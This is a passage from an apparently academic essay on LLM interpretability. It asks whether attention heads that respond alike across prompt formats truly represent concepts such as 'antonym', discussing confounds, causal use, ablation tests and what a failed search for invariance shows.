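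Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of an early Llama model. The probes' accuracy ranged from 72.2% to 97.3%, but it fell sharply, in some cases to below chance, when they were tested on negated versions of the statements. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the original statements.

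How much a fourth format matters depends partly on how we define representation. Harding defines it relative to a task, meaning a fixed set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. If the task is to complete word pairs in the three formats, a head could represent "antonym" for that task and fail everywhere else. Yetman objects that this explains too little. Having a map of Toronto explains why someone can get from any point in the city to any other, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Yetman's standard seems right for claims about abstract concepts, because such claims are interesting mainly for what they predict about untested prompts.

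Still, one failure doesn't show that the head encodes nothing abstract. Yetman also points out that behaviour is only ever robust over some range of conditions. Someone can be good at making friends, for example, without being able to befriend jellyfish. The concept "antonym in a list of exercises" is narrower than "antonym" but much broader than "antonym in English". A defender could therefore replace the second premise with a weaker one, that the tested formats are representative of other formats with solved examples. The conclusion would then cover only formats with solved examples.

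### A head that responds to the exercise

Translating *hot* to *chaud* and changing the answer from a word to a letter seems to leave the two prompts with little in common except the relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, the concept vectors even separate antonyms from synonyms, although their answers are similar kinds of words. This is the best support for the third premise.

An attention head could pass every test of invariance by recognising the kind of exercise in the prompt, even if its output doesn't depend on whether *cold* is the opposite of *hot*. Training text contains many vocabulary drills, and drills on opposites may have a typical look, with common adjectives paired with other common adjectives. Suppose a head adds one vector whenever a prompt looks like a drill on opposites, in any language or layout, and another when it looks like a drill on synonyms. Its output could stay the same across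 many new formats, but it would also stay the same if half the pairs in the drill were wrong.

Pohl and colleagues describe the same problem with apples. Neuroscientists are looking for brain activity that represents ripeness, but they test only a variety in which the ripe apples tend to be red. Activity that represents colour will then seem to represent ripeness. A better experiment would use apples that can be green when ripe, and check whether the activity still differs between ripe and unripe green ones. Pohl and colleagues call this conditional sensitivity:

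conditional sensitivity = I(s; r | n) / H(s | n)

Here s is the feature of interest (ripeness), r is the response, and n is the other feature (colour). H(s | n) is the uncertainty about s that remains after learning n, and I(s; r | n) is how much of that uncertainty the response removes.

The measure can expose a head that tracks only the kind of answer, such as the earlier one whose output is the same for antonyms, synonyms and effects. That head's output removes 76% of the uncertainty about which of the seven relations a prompt shows, but none of the uncertainty that remains once the kind of answer is known. Both figures are calculated on the assumption that the relations are equally common. To apply the measure to the drill head, researchers would need prompts that look like drills on opposites but show another relation, and no list of such confounds is complete. As Pohl and colleagues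 note, two features may vary together in an experiment but not outside it. Varying and randomising the conditions reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Is a detector enough?

Understanding opposites seems to involve more than detecting them. Someone who understands them knows that the relation is symmetric, that words with similar meanings tend to have similar opposites, and that *table* has no opposite. A single output vector is unlikely to contain all this knowledge.

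Harding discusses conceptual role semantics, the view that what a state represents depends on its role within the whole system. On that view, an attention head could detect a relation while other components handle what follows from it, so it may be a mistake to look for both in the head.

Yetman's account also doesn't require the head to have anything resembling human understanding. The kind of representation that cognitive scientists study need not be conscious, and Yetman counts feature detectors among the standard examples. Opiełka and colleagues also call their concept vectors feature detectors, because the vectors can indicate the right concept even when the model's answer is wrong. If a head responds to the relation itself, and the model relies on this response to handle opposites in many situations, then the head represents the relation.

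This reply is convincing for representation but less clearly so for concepts. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether a language model's representations are concepts. Barez and colleagues require only that a concept be a distinct and reusable unit of information, so a detector would probably qualify under their definition. If the definition instead requires inferences, such as working out that the opposite of *hot* is also an opposite of *scorching*, a detector would qualify only together with the components that draw those inferences.

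The reply doesn't apply to the head that responds to drills, since that head detects something else. Errors could help distinguish this head from one to which the reply does apply. Harding requires that a representation could, at least in principle, be wrong. In one of Harding's invented examples, the language model BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has treated *waltzes* as a verb. The state for "verb" is wrong because it leads later processing to treat a noun as a verb.

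For concept heads, a researcher could look for prompts that contain synonym pairs but trigger the head's antonym output. If the model then tends to answer with opposites, later layers may be using the output as "antonym", in which case the head has misrepresented the prompt. If the model still answers with synonyms, the output either means something weaker or has little influence. Wrong answers alone don't prove that the head influenced them, because an earlier component may have caused both the head's error and the wrong answers. To rule that out, the researcher would have to correct the head's output and check whether the answer changes.

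Yetman doesn't require the possibility of error, partly because an inaccurate representation doesn't necessarily cause failure. A driver who uses only highways can get around with a map that misplaces everything else. So correct answers don't guarantee that a head's output was accurate.

### A signal that nothing reads

A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets. It also carries information about the ink available at the factory where it was printed, but drivers don't act on that. Yetman uses this example to show why carrying information is not enough for representation. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

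- **Information:** the state carries information about the feature.
- **Exploitability:** the system can use that information.
- **Behaviour:** using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature.
- **Role:** the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

A concept score tests only the first condition. Harding likewise separates carrying information from using it. The philosopher Nicholas Shea also holds that correlation with the world is not enough, and that internal states must interact in processes that serve some task.

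A head could write a perfect antonym signal into a direction of the residual stream that no later component reads. Its concept score could reach the maximum, yet removing the signal would change no answer. Pohl and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which activity spills over from a brain area that represents an apple's ripeness into one that plays no part in the decision to eat it. Activity in the second area would still predict whether the person eats the apple, because it reflects the same signal as the area that does affect the decision. So showing that a head's output predicts the model's answer doesn't establish that the model uses that output.

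Training gives some reason to doubt that language models contain many useless signals. It adjusts a head's weights according to their effect on the model's predictions, so it doesn't favor encoding a concept neatly in a direction that the rest of the model doesn't use. A head that encodes seven relations in several formats probably helps with some predictions, although perhaps at other positions or in other kinds of text.

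However, a head might show this pattern without any training. If the residual stream already groups prompts by concept, the output of a head that reads from it will keep some of that grouping. Even a random projection onto 128 dimensions usually changes a cosine similarity by less than 0.1. Researchers could measure the effect by keeping a head's attention weights, replacing its value and output matrices with random ones, and recomputing the concept score. If the score hardly fell, the grouping would come from the head's input and not from what those matrices had learned.

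The steering experiments are better evidence of exploitability than a linear probe's success, since later layers do respond to enlarged concept vectors. Yetman argues that information is exploitable if a small linear probe can find it, because a large network could learn anything that such a probe can. But a trained model's weights are fixed, and they may not use the direction the probe finds, even though training could have produced weights that do.

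Harding proposes a test of actual use. The researcher changes an activation so that it carries less information about one property, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how later layers read the activation, so Harding uses a range of probes as stand-ins for them. The change must make every plausible and successful probe less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every such probe g

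Here h is the original activation, a(h) is the changed activation, and H is the entropy of the probe's prediction, which is high when the prediction is uncertain. Probes for other properties should give about the same predictions as before the change.

Researchers could adapt this to a concept head by moving each output towards the average for its format:

new output = old output − average for this relation and format + average for this format

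This removes the consistent difference between relations but keeps the format and most of the effect of the particular words, so it is more precise than setting the whole output to zero. The damage should also be specific. In Yetman's example, removing a state that encodes parts of speech should make parts of speech harder to identify. If removing it only makes dogs harder to tell from horses, the state has a different role. Likewise, removing the relation signal from a concept head should impair performance on opposites and plurals more than on arithmetic.

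If disabling concept heads had no effect on the model's output, they could still have a causal role, because another circuit might produce the same output without them. Concept heads could be redundant in this way if they form a backup circuit, as Opiełka and colleagues suggest they might.

The same head may also matter on some prompts and not on others. In Yetman's comparison, a realistic sculpture represents something in a gallery but not when someone uses it as a paperweight. Concept heads might affect which relation the model applies when a prompt mixes two, but have almost no effect when every example shows the same one. The fourth premise would then be true only of mixed prompts.

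The philosophical accounts don't flatly rule out a representation that the model doesn't use. Yetman presents the four conditions as sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary, and Harding calls the criteria building blocks for a theory. So Opiełka and colleagues can consistently say that concept heads represent concepts but are not the main cause of the model's answers. But the less the model uses these heads, the less their abstractness explains about its behaviour.

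### When a search finds no invariance

The opposite argument, also common, fails at both steps. If a search finds no component that responds alike across formats, the model may still have the concept. Even if the model lacks the concept, its behaviour may still generalise.

A probe can perform poorly even when the property it tests for is present in the activations, though *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey, notes that researchers often take poor performance to mean the property is missing. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small model, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. When they labeled each square as black, white or empty, only nonlinear probes could read its state from the activations. Nanda and colleagues later used the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and a linear probe worked. They could also flip a square from "yours" to "mine" by adding a vector, and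 the model's predicted moves changed to match. The model had encoded the board linearly all along, but the first labels did not match that encoding.

The label "antonym" might also group different relations together. *Hot* and *cold* are ends of a scale, *alive* and *dead* exclude each other, and *tie* and *untie* reverse an action. A model could encode each relation consistently across formats without having one direction for all of them.

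A concept may also have several encodings. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a network may contain many kinds of representation, so there is no reason to expect a single one. Pohl and colleagues note that if brain activity for a sound and for a sight don't match, the two senses may represent the same feature separately. They add that a brain may represent a feature only when a task requires it. So although invariance is good evidence for a representation, its absence is hard to interpret.

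An encoding that varies across surface forms can still contain information about the concept. Later stages in a causal chain can preserve or lose information about the original input, but they can't add any. An invariant encoding late in the chain must therefore draw on information that was already present earlier in a less convenient form. For example, sophisticated decoders can identify an object's category from activity in the brain's early visual areas, long before the stage at which activity becomes largely independent of the object's orientation.

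A failed search for an invariant encoding is stronger evidence against one when the search would have been more likely to find it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an invariant encoding, and the search never reports one that isn't there. A failure lowers that probability to about 29% if the search would find a real encoding 60% of the time, and to about 5% if it would find one 95% of the time. Researchers could estimate this detection rate by adding an artificial concept signal of known strength to the recorded outputs and measuring how often the search detects it.

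Missing invariance does not necessarily mean poor generalisation either. A model could encode opposites separately in English and French and still answer correctly in both languages, as long as it used the right encoding for each prompt. It could also cope with a new format by treating it like a familiar one. The "previous" and "next" results fit this explanation, since Llama 3.1 70B did well on familiar lists without a clearly invariant head. Opiełka and colleagues (2026) suggest that solving analogies may not depend mainly on the most abstract representations.

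Behaviour is equally uncertain evidence of internal representations. In one of Yetman's examples, Maha has to drive an unfamiliar route to collect her children from school. She could get there by using a map, trying every road, or happening to follow a rule such as always turning right. She could also have an accurate map and fail to arrive because of roadworks. Similarly, a model that fails letter puzzles may still have a concept of "next" that it couldn't apply there.

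The direct way to test whether behaviour generalises is to use cases left out of training. Li and colleagues retrained Othello-GPT without a quarter of the possible games. It then made legal moves 99.98% of the time on the full range of games, compared with 99.99% for the version trained on the full range. Researchers who study Llama or Qwen can't remove a prompt format from completed training, but they can invent formats that are unlikely to occur in the training text and measure accuracy on them for relations with and without an invariant encoding. If accuracy fell equally for both, invariance would be a poor predictor of generalisation.
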